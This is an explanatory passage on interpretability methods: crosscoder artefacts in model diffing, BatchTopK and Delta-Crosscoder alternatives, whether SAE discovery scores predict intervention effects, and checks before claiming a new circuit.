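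The penalty can erase a weak direction. Suppose that a feature of strength 1 contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model and one of length 0.3 to the base model. If the crosscoder gives the base direction a length of d, the loss is (0.3 − d)² + λd. With λ = 0.8, the loss is lowest at d = 0, while the same calculation for the chat model gives a length of 0.6. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model also has it, and its contribution to the base model becomes part of the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

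The penalty also allows the crosscoder to split one shared feature into two, one for each model. Together, the two features incur a penalty of fⱼ‖dⱼ^base‖ + fⱼ‖dⱼ^chat‖, the same as the shared feature. BatchTopK, a training method that has no penalty on vector length, instead limits the number of active features across a batch of inputs. This discourages splitting because the two features count as two towards that limit.

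To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues take a feature's contribution to the chat model and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations. They divide that multiple by the one that best fits the chat model's activations. The ratio is close to 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and close to 1 if both models have it equally. In the example above, it is 0.3.

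They tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder trained with the penalty had 3,176 features that appeared exclusive to the chat model, and most failed the test. With BatchTopK, most of the apparently exclusive features passed. Some of these respond to false information from the user, and others to requests that the model refuses.

Minder and colleagues then added features' chat contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. For the first nine tokens measured, the half of the selected BatchTopK features that seemed most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap between the predictions, while the other half closed 6%. But over full responses, the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than its reconstruction did, so much of what fine-tuning changed was still in that error.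 The method also cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an older one that now activates on different inputs.

Other crosscoders divide the dictionary into shared features and features that only one model can use. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) describe this design in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. In an artificial test with known answers, it found more of the exclusive features but also produced more false positives. They consider that a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than flagging too many. A reserved feature has zero length in the other model by design, so its length is no longer evidence that it is exclusive.

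Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore test exclusivity separately. They fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to translate the feature's direction, and steer both models. If the two models' answers change in the same way, the feature was not exclusive. By this test, their reserved features were more exclusive than those from a standard crosscoder. One of these reserved features, found in Qwen3-8B, controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

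Small changes are easier to miss. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delta-Crosscoder* that narrow fine-tuning may change behaviour a lot but barely affect the reconstruction error, so an ordinary crosscoder uses its features for what the models share. They also train their version to predict the difference between the two models' activations, using only unshared features. Across ten fine-tuned models, it found directions that changed the trained behaviour when added or subtracted. A simpler method that examines activation differences without an SAE did about as well.

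### From a discovery score to an effect

Researchers often rank a dictionary's features by how closely each feature's activity follows a behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that such scores do not generally determine the effect of changing a feature. Its simplest example is again a network that stores a number twice but uses only one copy.

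They compare these scores with an estimate of the intervention's effect, calculated from gradients, as are the attribution scores used to find circuits. In four models, the estimate correctly predicted whether deleting a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe was right in only 17% to 35%. The probe did worse than guessing partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and it often predicted no change for features that were inactive at the one token it read.

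Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the top-ranked feature in Gemma-2-9B barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while deleting the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how often this happens. They still recommend using discovery scores to find candidates. Their own estimate also becomes unreliable for large changes, so researchers have to test those directly.

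### Checks for a claim of a new circuit

A researcher who claims to have found a new circuit should say which library it is new to. It may be missing from one SAE dictionary, from a catalogue of known circuits, or from the same model before fine-tuning, and each claim needs different evidence.

The first check is whether known features or circuits can explain the same observations. Leeman and colleagues say that before claiming a new material, a chemist should test every known compound that could plausibly be present, including the starting materials. For a circuit, the researcher would try combinations of known parts and report every combination that fits well, as Dara does for phases. The comparison also has to allow for variation in the known parts. Retrieval heads in Qwen2.5, for example, attend to a different token from those in Llama, so a researcher whose library held only the Llama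 pattern would wrongly report them as new. The researcher should set the allowed variation in advance, based on how much the known circuit differs between models.

The result should then recur with other random seeds and other analysis methods. Many SAE features change with the seed, and attribution methods often disagree about which components belong to a circuit. Several learned societies in chemistry similarly require a measurement of a new material's composition as well as its structure. The researcher should also run the whole procedure on an untrained network or with random directions, to see how many "new circuits" it finds where there are none.

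Finally, the circuit needs to be tested by intervention. The expected effect should be stated beforehand and compared with the effect of changing a random set of components of the same size. Intervening on SAE features can mislead if nobody has checked that the features recur across training seeds. In five models where one direction dominates the activations, Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much deleting them harmed the model's predictions. On average, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained with another seed.

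Many of these features rebuild the dominant direction together, and their contributions in other directions cancel out, so deleting one feature leaves some of those contributions uncancelled. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each feature outside the dominant direction, and this caused 88% to 100% of the damage. The harm was real, but it came from how the SAE had divided up the activation. When they trained SAEs without the dominant direction and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. A researcher can also avoid the problem by intervening directly on the attention heads and neurons thought to form the circuit.

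To test whether fine-tuning created the circuit, the researcher should also intervene on the base model. Kassem and colleagues do this by adding the direction they found to the base model's activations. If the base model then shows the fine-tuned behaviour, it was already able to respond to that direction, and fine-tuning may only have made the direction active more often.
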